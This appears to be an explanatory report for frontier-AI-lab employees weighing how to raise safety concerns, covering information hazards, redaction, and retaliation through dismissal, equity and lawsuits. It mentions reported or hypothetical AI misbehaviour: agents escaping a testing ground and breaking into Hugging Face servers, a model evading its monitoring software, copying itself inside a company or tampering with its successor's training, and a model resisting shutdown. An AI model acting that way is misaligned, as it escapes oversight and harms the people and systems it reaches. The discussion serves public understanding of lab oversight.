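# Information hazards and the costs of public disclosure for employees of frontier AI labs

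## What can an employee of an AI lab do with a concern?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their products are foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers developers that have begun to train at least one model with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Developers that also have yearly revenue above $500 million face stricter duties.

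An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows things about a lab that the public does not. Insiders who come to believe that their company is running a risk nobody outside can see have to decide whom to tell. Some of what they know is confidential, meaning that they have agreed not to share it or are legally required not to. Some of it may also pose an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. These categories only partly overlap. A lab's office lease is confidential but harmless, while a reliable method for getting a model to help design a pathogen would be hazardous even if no contract covered it.

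### What insiders can see

Labs run their newest models internally, often long before release, and outsiders normally have no access to them. In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR needed the companies' agreement to see what staff see in an ordinary week.

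Staff also know how the company tested a model, which can differ from what readers of the published results would assume. In April 2025, insiders told journalists anonymously that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns, includes this case in a collection of 22.

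Employees may also know about security incidents and internal arguments that outsiders don't. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The public learned of the break-in when the company chose to announce it. Usually only employees know who objected to what before such an incident and how managers answered.

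Labs give reasons for withholding safety information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons may well be right, but withholding the information leaves the public dependent on insiders. Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it.

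### A skipped test

A hypothetical case makes the options easier to compare. An engineer works at a lab whose published safety framework promises that, before anyone uses a new model, even internally, the lab will test whether it tries to evade the software that monitors it. The engineer finds that colleagues have been using a new model for two weeks as a coding agent with access to the company's own systems, and that the log has no record of the test.

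Some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For instance, a model might set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before public release would come too late to address these risks.

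Still, the engineer does not know very much. Another team may have run the test under a different name. A committee may have granted an exception, for good reasons or bad ones, or somebody may have forgotten to run the test.

### Six routes, from the fewest listeners to the most

**A manager or a hotline.** The smallest step is to ask the manager, who may know about the exception or may order the test. This is also the quickest remedy, because anyone further away has to persuade the company to do what the manager can do directly. If the manager is the problem, most large companies have another way to report a concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers staff a compliance team and an anonymous hotline, and lists noncompliance with the company's safety framework as an example of a concern worth raising. The compliance team consults experts and then either passes the matter up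 or concludes that the right people have already made the decision. The engineer has no control over which of these happens. Anonymity also offers limited protection, because if only five people can read the test log, the report probably came from one of them.

**The board.** Directors can call the chief executive to account, which a compliance officer cannot. Under OpenAI's policy, the compliance team, working with experts, decides whether to send a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. In the case of the skipped test, a board would probably care less about the missing run than about how a model went into use without anyone noticing the gap. It would also ask the responsible executives for their version of events, and the engineer may never hear what they said.

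**An external evaluator** is an outside organisation that a lab allows to examine its models or practices under agreed terms. In autumn 2026 labs began to embed these evaluators in their organisations. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators get access comparable to an employee's, talk directly to staff and can report incidents. An evaluator with that access could search for the missing test, ask other teams about it and publish a finding, but could not order the company to stop using the model. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a policy paper of September 2026, recommends clear mechanisms for escalating what they find. In November OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of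 embedded assessments*. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An employee who talks to an outside evaluator loses control over how the employer will later classify the conversation. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in autumn 2026, and Korbak said the company's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It has not published the specifics, so an outsider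 cannot tell which account is right. An employee at another lab would be prudent to get written permission before talking to an evaluator.

**A regulator.** In California an employee can go to the state's Attorney General, and in Europe to the European AI Office, which runs an online tool for whistleblowers. Unlike anyone on the earlier routes, a regulator can make the company pay a penalty. SB 53 makes the commitments in a large lab's published framework legally binding, and Kodama and Chen put the maximum penalty for breaking them at $1 million per violation. The engineer's case therefore depends heavily on the framework's wording. If the lab promised to run the test before internal use, skipping it looks like a violation. If the lab promised it only before public release, the engineer may have found a danger without a breach, and the case for a penalty is much weaker. After receiving the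 report, officials decide whether to investigate, how fast, and what to ask the company, whose managers may guess who made the report.

An employee can take a concern to a **journalist**, who can look for a second source, ask the company for comment and publish. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, judged this perhaps the most effective way to raise an urgent and significant concern, but preferred more structured channels if they existed. The source gives up control over the story's timing, wording and headline. An engineer who says "I can find no record of the test" might read the next morning that the lab never ran it. The company may also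 try to identify the source. AIWI's collection includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen the information in leaked stories.

**The public.** The last route is to tell the public directly. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and a US senator who agreed with them said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). A post about the skipped test could force the lab to run it within the day. But it would also reach competitors, hackers and frightened strangers at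 the same time as everyone else, and the engineer could not take it back if a colleague then produced the test results.

### Leaks, whistleblowing, resignations and open letters

News reports often treat leaking and whistleblowing as the same thing. A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information to people outside the company, often anonymous. The term applies whatever the motive, so an employee who gives a product launch date to a gossip site has leaked. Whistleblowing is an insider's report of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who reports a danger to the company's hotline is whistleblowing without leaking. An engineer who gives the test log to a newspaper is plausibly doing both, and the label can then be disputed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that companies sometimes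 insist a press source is merely a disgruntled employee.

An employee can resign publicly without disclosing anything confidential. Coxon's posts, as Huamani reports them, gave his judgement about where the industry is heading. They carried weight because he put his name to them and had spent three years doing research at the two companies. Staff who remained at Anthropic added to that weight by publicly endorsing his warning. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) identifies these endorsements as the difference from earlier resignations.

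An open letter spreads the exposure over several signatories and usually makes a demand. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, protested in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 also wrote an open letter, dated October 8, in which they urged the company to keep its commitment to outside auditors and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

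### What binds an employee to silence

A non-disclosure agreement bars employees from sharing certain confidential information outside the company. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, and can restrict much more speech because it can cover criticism based entirely on public facts. Until a scandal in 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing broad versions of both and losing equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them for life from criticising the company, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions.

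Information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect it, whether or not the employee has signed a confidentiality agreement. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even criminal charges. Federal law makes an exception for someone who reveals one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but the exception does not cover disclosure to a newspaper.

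In the case of the skipped test, the engineer's non-disclosure agreement almost certainly covers the log. The test's design might be a trade secret, but the fact that nobody ran it probably isn't, since a rival gains little from knowing it. Wilson and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a lab's safety processes, which may give it a competitive edge, and the findings those processes produce. An insider can often describe the danger without revealing commercially valuable details. A lawyer can advise on whether a particular sentence would disclose protected information, and it is best to ask before making the first report, even an internal one.

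### Who pays

Raising a concern can harm three parties. The first is the speaker, who may lose a job, equity, a career in a small industry or, if the company sponsors their visa, the right to stay in the country. Even an internal report carries some of this risk. AIWI notes that US states do not consistently protect people who raise concerns as part of their job, as safety testers do.

The company may lose secrets to competitors, customers to bad publicity, and the trust that lets colleagues write frankly to one another. It can suffer these losses even when it has done nothing wrong.

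Public disclosure can also harm people who have no say in it. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law broad enough to protect public disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce those capabilities. An account of the skipped test that explains which kinds of evasion the monitoring software misses would help anyone trying to get past it. If it turns out that the test did take place, the disclosure will have alarmed the public without reason, and fewer people may listen to the next warning.

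Staying silent also carries risks. If the model does try to evade its monitors, it goes on working inside the company's systems with nobody looking for the problem, and the people it might harm never get the chance to object. How serious these risks are depends on how likely the danger is, which the engineer cannot judge alone. Silence also hides patterns. Wilson and colleagues describe employees of the aircraft maker Boeing who had each observed safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could present the whole story and the company could dismiss them one at a time. If an engineer two teams away noticed the same gap with the previous model and kept quiet, neither engineer knows that the lab has now skipped the test twice.

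## Which facts inside a lab are dangerous to publish?

The engineer who finds no record of a safety test knows that the test seems to be missing, what it measures, how the monitoring software works and what the new model can do. Some of this information would help an attacker or a competitor, and some would only make the company look bad. Much of the vocabulary for telling these apart comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which catalogues ways knowledge can do harm. The catalogue can show an insider what might go wrong, but it can't settle whether to publish, because it does not try to estimate how common such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of information.

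### Only true information counts

Bostrom's definition covers true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", whether or not it has spread yet. According to a guide written for the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The guide recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to all biological research, for example. By that standard, a manager who tells an engineer that a finding is hazardous should be able to say roughly who might misuse it and how.

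Bostrom leaves false information out of his definition of an information hazard because many of the ways it hurts people are obvious. Suppose a contractor falsely tells a reporter that a lab's model has designed a working pathogen. The story could frighten millions of people and get a researcher harassed, but it would not be an information hazard, because the harm comes from people believing something untrue. The lab could rebut the story with evidence, whereas checking a true recipe for a pathogen would only confirm that it works.

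Companies can also do harm by making false statements that reassure people who ought to worry. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

### How a fact gets out, and what it does

Bostrom sorts hazards by the form in which information travels and again by its effect, so one leak can belong to several types.

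A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An example in an AI lab would be a file of prompts that got a model to answer questions about weapons.

An idea hazard needs no such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible can also make others more likely to achieve it. Rival labs are very well prepared, with the staff, the chips and a long list of things to try. Suppose a rival has ten plausible ways to improve a model's performance on long tasks, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test. Trying them one at a time in random order would take five and a half attempts on average, or sixteen and a half months. An employee who mentions over dinner which one worked cuts that to three months without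 sharing any code. Even hearing only that one of them worked would help a rival that had failed four times and was about to give up, because it would now keep going.

Facts that anyone can look up may still create an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and doesn't know which are best, so pointing out the potent ones saves them the search. Suppose a safety researcher posts that, of forty published tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, one works on every model the lab has tried. Attackers could already find all forty, but now they know which to try first. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices an attempt to suppress an idea may infer that it is valuable. A lab that sends its lawyers after one blog post out of hundreds may lead attackers to that post.

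A template hazard arises when people can copy a way of working. A description of how a lab divides research among its AI agents might let a competitor reorganise along the same lines, even if it reveals no technical secrets. People can also copy bad habits. If a lab skips a test, releases the model and suffers no consequences, managers at other labs may decide they can skip it too.

In a signalling hazard, the risk comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom describes serious academics who avoid a topic because it attracts cranks, which leaves the topic to less able people. An employee who thinks a model is resisting shutdown might say nothing for fear of looking alarmist, and the lab would lose the observation.

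The remaining types concern effects. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival learns something and grows stronger, as it might from a leaked launch date. An intellectual property hazard is the special case in which the rival obtains a firm's protected know-how, such as its training code. The same news can have both commercial and public value. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. Competitors could use that in their planning, and the public learned that the company thought its existing controls inadequate.

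Knowledge can also endanger the person who has it, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. Two doctors who refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife were later condemned in a supposedly unrelated trial and executed. The stakes in a lab are far lower, but an engineer who opened the test log becomes a suspect as soon as a newspaper reports the gap, even if someone else was the source. An employee with access to a valuable model might also interest a foreign intelligence service.

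An embarrassment hazard is the risk that disclosing awkward facts, such as messages in which an executive mocks a safety researcher, will cause distress or damage a reputation. The harm can extend beyond the company. Bostrom cites evidence from a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee that publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. Lab staff who expect their safety meetings to end up in the press may likewise stop putting objections in writing.

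### Six disclosures

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers harm to anyone, including deserved harm to a company. The 2021 survey *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* applies the definition to what models might reveal, with examples ranging from a health diagnosis that upsets a patient to trade secrets whose disclosure damages a business. So a manager can correctly call a document an information hazard without giving any reason to keep it from the public.

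Bostrom offers a way to narrow the term "information hazard". If information lets someone do justifiable harm, as when the police learn where a criminal is, that possibility should not count as a risk, although the criminal will see it as one. A company that loses customers because they learn that it broke a safety promise is in a somewhat similar position, since the customers were entitled to make that choice knowing the facts.

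An insider therefore needs to know whom a disclosure would hurt. The table shows whom it would usually hurt for six kinds of information, assuming that the insider reveals nothing else.

| What the insider reveals | Who is most likely to suffer | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The public and the company | Anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and rivals get the finished product |
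| An unpatched software flaw | Users and the company | Attackers can exploit it until someone fixes it |
| A training method | The company, and sometimes the public | Rivals save time and money, and dangerous abilities may spread sooner |
| A dangerous-capability test result | Depends on the detail | A summary informs the public, while prompts and procedures can help attackers |
| A skipped safety test | The company | It loses trust and may face a penalty |
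| A broken public promise | The company | It loses trust and may face a penalty |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists them among the company's critical assets and describes protecting unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by several people. A lab can't recall copied weights the way it can close a user's account. An insider would probably never need to publish weights to convey a safety concern, since a description of what the model does would normally be enough.

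The danger from an unpatched flaw shrinks or ends when someone fixes it. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms. If an employee had announced the gap in December 2025, the disclosure would have been hazardous because all of them could have learned about it while the filters were still off. Anthropic disclosed the lapse, including the dates and the number of exchanges, after it had ended, when the information was of little use to an attacker.

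A training method mostly matters to competitors. It is harder to say whether it also endangers the public, because that depends on what the method makes possible and whether faster progress is itself dangerous. Bostrom uses a separate category, the development hazard, for advances that create harmful capabilities regardless of which competitor gets them. People at the same lab may disagree about whether a new method is a development hazard, and the employee who knows the method best may not be able to judge.

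The danger of publishing results from a dangerous-capability test depends mostly on the level of detail. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Announcing that a model has reached that tier gives the public important information about the product, while publishing the test transcripts might show an attacker which questions to ask. Even disclosing only the tier carries some risk, because it identifies a model worth stealing or tricking, but companies routinely accept that risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to publishing its models' risk classifications and information about their capabilities and limitations.

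News that a lab skipped a safety test usually gives outsiders very little to misuse. But if the test covered the safeguards on a model already on sale, attackers might take the news as a hint that nobody had checked for weaknesses. That worry is slight for the engineer's model, which only colleagues can use.

Broken promises are usually even safer to discuss, and people sometimes debate them entirely in public. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its safety policy with version 3.0, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI was milder in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. Anyone could compare the two versions and take a side without putting other people at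 risk.

Often, though, only staff can tell whether a company has kept its word. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The missing fact may be as mundane as the date on which a team ran a test. An employee's confidentiality agreement could well cover that date because it is in internal records. Publishing it could be embarrassing, but it would not help anyone hurt people.

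An employee who notices that two published papers, read together, describe a way to make a pathogen more dangerous should not post the connection, whether or not a contract forbids it. A non-disclosure agreement is a poor guide to what is dangerous, because it can cover harmless information and leave out dangerous information. Breaking one can have serious consequences for the employee even when the information endangers nobody.

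### How companies use the term

Companies tend to give safety and commercial reasons for withholding information together. The sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 promised to be open with the public unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). They also promised to share what they could not publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. On its face, the promise requires a company to weigh its own loss against the public's gain, so it can't withhold a fact merely because a competitor would like to know it.

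Microsoft, one of the signatories, uses Bostrom's term more narrowly than he does. In its framework, the company promises to limit "information hazards" that might threaten safety or security when it publishes facts about its models. It excludes trade secrets and embarrassment from the term, and promises separately to protect commercially sensitive material.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives four main reasons for redacting the company's public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, privacy, and public safety, which covers information that people could exploit to cause harm. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that lets OpenAI redact its published safety results to protect intellectual property or safety, and they recommend that companies set their redaction criteria in advance. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, but they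 must justify the redactions on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity.

Even when a policy separates these reasons, readers may not be able to tell which one applies to a missing paragraph. The published version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a note that the internal version has more detail on "sensitive content", such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. In its scaling policy, Anthropic now promises to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many of the justifications will be very general.

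### Can a company hide misconduct behind the label?

A lab can call a document too dangerous to publish when it is merely embarrassing, and it has an incentive to do so because the people making that decision often work for the company that would be embarrassed. Bostrom acknowledges that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy.

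Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, drug and chemical companies to describe how AI developers might obscure risks. A firm can influence which research happens, control who sees the results, cast doubt on evidence it dislikes, or avoid acknowledging a danger. Calling something an information hazard would be one way to control who sees it. It would probably work better than calling it a trade secret, because an employee who would defy the company to protect the public may hesitate when told that speaking would endanger the public.

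An insider or a company can often remove the dangerous details and still report the concern. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to synthesise the drug. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Whenever researchers withheld something, a public log would record what kind of material it was, which level applied, when they would reconsider and who signed the decision. Readers would then know that something was missing and whom to challenge.

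Navaie warns that without such a procedure, the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". A review committee would therefore have to state who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure should apply, and when to review the decision. A missing answer to any of these questions would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The scheme is weaker for companies, because a lab's own safety team may replace the external expert when the subject is proprietary. It would still require a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk and for anything more consequential.

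Some checks on redaction already exist. METR stated at the top of its report on four companies' internal AI agents that, except where it said otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR tried to indicate wherever nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. Anthropic also says it will show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something essential, though this depends on some of them being willing to speak up.

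An employee can apply the same method to a single concern. The engineer could write, "The lab promised to run this test before internal use. Colleagues have used the model for two weeks, and I can find no record of the test." Neither sentence reveals how the test works or what the monitoring software misses. If a manager still called the note hazardous, the engineer could ask the committee's first question, which is who could misuse the note and how.

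Redaction has limits, however. Bostrom points out that partial information is sometimes the source of the danger, and that the remedy is then to provide more. For example, a report that a model helped a tester plan an attack is alarming if readers don't know that the lab had switched off the safeguards for the test. In other cases, an employee can hardly describe the concern without revealing the hazard. Suppose an employee knows an easy way to defeat the safeguards on a model that millions of people use, and the company refuses to fix it. A detailed public warning would give attackers the method. If the warning were vague, attackers would still learn that an easy method exists, and nobody else could check the claim.

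In a case like that, the full account has to go to someone who can act on it and keep it secret. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government can assure them of good information security. Good security would matter even more for a working attack, because a careless recipient could do as much damage as a newspaper that published it.

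## What does an employee risk by speaking in public?

An employee can face severe retaliation for a warning even after removing every hazardous detail from it. The lab controls the employee's salary, shares, access to information and sometimes visa, so it can punish them for speaking without going to court. Going public is riskier than complaining internally, because any future employer can look up who spoke.

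### Dismissal

Most OpenAI staff work at will, Transformer notes, so the company can dismiss them at any time for almost any reason. An employee who thinks they were fired for a safety warning has to show it, and the company can usually point to another reason. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company can see that. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to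 safety*, reports similarly conflicting accounts about the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn.

People who are not employees can lose their access. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was one of the outsiders who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for flaws before its release. He thought the testing was inadequate and the early safety measures were ineffective, and he eventually took these concerns to OpenAI's board. He recounts in the podcast's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* that the company then removed him from the project.

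The best-known dismissal of this kind is that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and press reports at the time said the company accused him of leaking. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that the company's defences against theft by foreign governments were too weak. He said he gave it to some board members after a security incident, and the personnel department gave him a warning for sharing it. By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive material first and that colleagues often shared safety ideas this way. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning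 him again, because of the earlier memo.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides seem to accept that he shared something outside the company, but they disagree about whether he would have kept his job if he hadn't gone to the board. Labenz summarises the case as a firing for breaking the chain of command, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's version than to OpenAI's. The public evidence doesn't show which version is right. But even on OpenAI's version, anyone planning to complain about a lab would be wise to follow its information rules more strictly than their colleagues do, because a small breach gives the lab a reason to dismiss them that is unrelated to the complaint.

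### Three ways to lose shares

Frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, usually shares or similar units that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose a lab grants an engineer $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If the engineer leaves after eighteen months, $1.5 million has vested and the engineer forfeits the other $2.5 million.

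Employees who leave a lab for any reason forfeit their unvested equity, so the lab needs no special contract to take it. This gives the lab strong leverage over current staff, though that leverage weakens as each grant vests unless the lab keeps making new ones. It gives the lab no leverage over people who have already left.

A company should not be able to take away an employee's vested shares unless a clause lets it cancel them or buy them back cheaply. The employee may not notice such a clause until the last week of work.

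Shares that are hard to sell give a company leverage even when nobody disputes who owns them. Private companies' shares have no open market, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from employees. If the company decides who may take part, it can leave a former employee rich on paper but unable to pay a lawyer. This leverage can last for years after the job ends, until the person has sold all their shares or the shares trade freely.

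### The OpenAI exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox made public the agreements that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign. Besides imposing a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, they forbade former employees to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The secrecy clause helped keep the practice going because people who had signed could not warn the next person to leave.

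Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. He put about $2 million at risk, which according to AIWI was 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Someone with children or debts might find that choice impossible.

The day after the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Within days Vox published more documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the documents closely, but it makes his claim that he didn't know about the provision harder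 to believe. Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one departing employee objected to the threat of cancellation, the company replied that people who didn't sign might be unable to take part in future tender offers.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would drop them from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from those terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The letter left ordinary confidentiality duties in place. It did not mention tender offers, but CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would from then on treat current and former staff alike in share sales.

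It is unclear how much freer former staff felt. AIWI cites a post on the forum LessWrong, according to which the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and only five had publicly confirmed their release. Others may also have been released but had no reason to announce it.

Critics of OpenAI's exit agreements had objected mainly to the ban on public criticism, but a later complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about the agreements and asked the agency to enforce its rules against them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Staff apparently had to ask permission before raising a concern with a regulator.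 OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

In a letter to Altman on August 1, the Republican senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. Any requests for permission would have given OpenAI a record of who wanted to talk to the government and what about. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, and The Information reports that it has since removed the exit requirement.

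### Lawsuits

A lab can sue a former employee for breach of contract, taking trade secrets, or both, and can ask a court to forbid further disclosures. Bullock and Arnold think that some attempts to enforce broad agreements against real whistleblowers would fail, but that the threat of a suit could still deter people. The company has lawyers on staff and can wait, while the former employee may spend a year's savings on a defence before a judge decides whether the contract was enforceable.

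The dispute may not reach a public court. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, its parent Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. At a London event in late 2025, Transformer reported, she mimed sealing her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

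The restrictions can burden employees long before anyone sues. Wilkins (November 2026) reported growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London with legally binding limits on what staff may say, in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Researchers there want to discuss the risks of AI publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Groups that support whistleblowers have also received legal threats. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI has not named the company.

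People who speak while trying to respect an agreement may have to leave out the facts that would make others believe them. When Kokotajlo and other insiders went public in June 2024, his only specific complaint in the main news story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests the agreements the insiders had signed might explain why their charges seemed thin. They may also have had little more to report.

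### Later jobs and the right to stay

Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, estimates that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems at frontier labs. In a field that small, an employee who speaks out can lose job opportunities even without a blacklist. A hiring manager with two good candidates may choose the one who has never given internal documents to a reporter, and the rejected candidate will never learn why.

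The consequences of speaking in public vary widely. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies. Three founded organisations that work on holding AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they raised concerns about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at the carmaker Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Founding a charity may suit a campaigner better than a researcher who wanted to keep training models.

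Foreign staff also risk having to leave the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. A claim for wrongful dismissal usually takes far longer, so even an employee with a strong case might have to pursue it from abroad. The studies of whistleblowers and lab staff discussed below include no figures on how many people stay quiet for this reason.

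### Colleagues and influence

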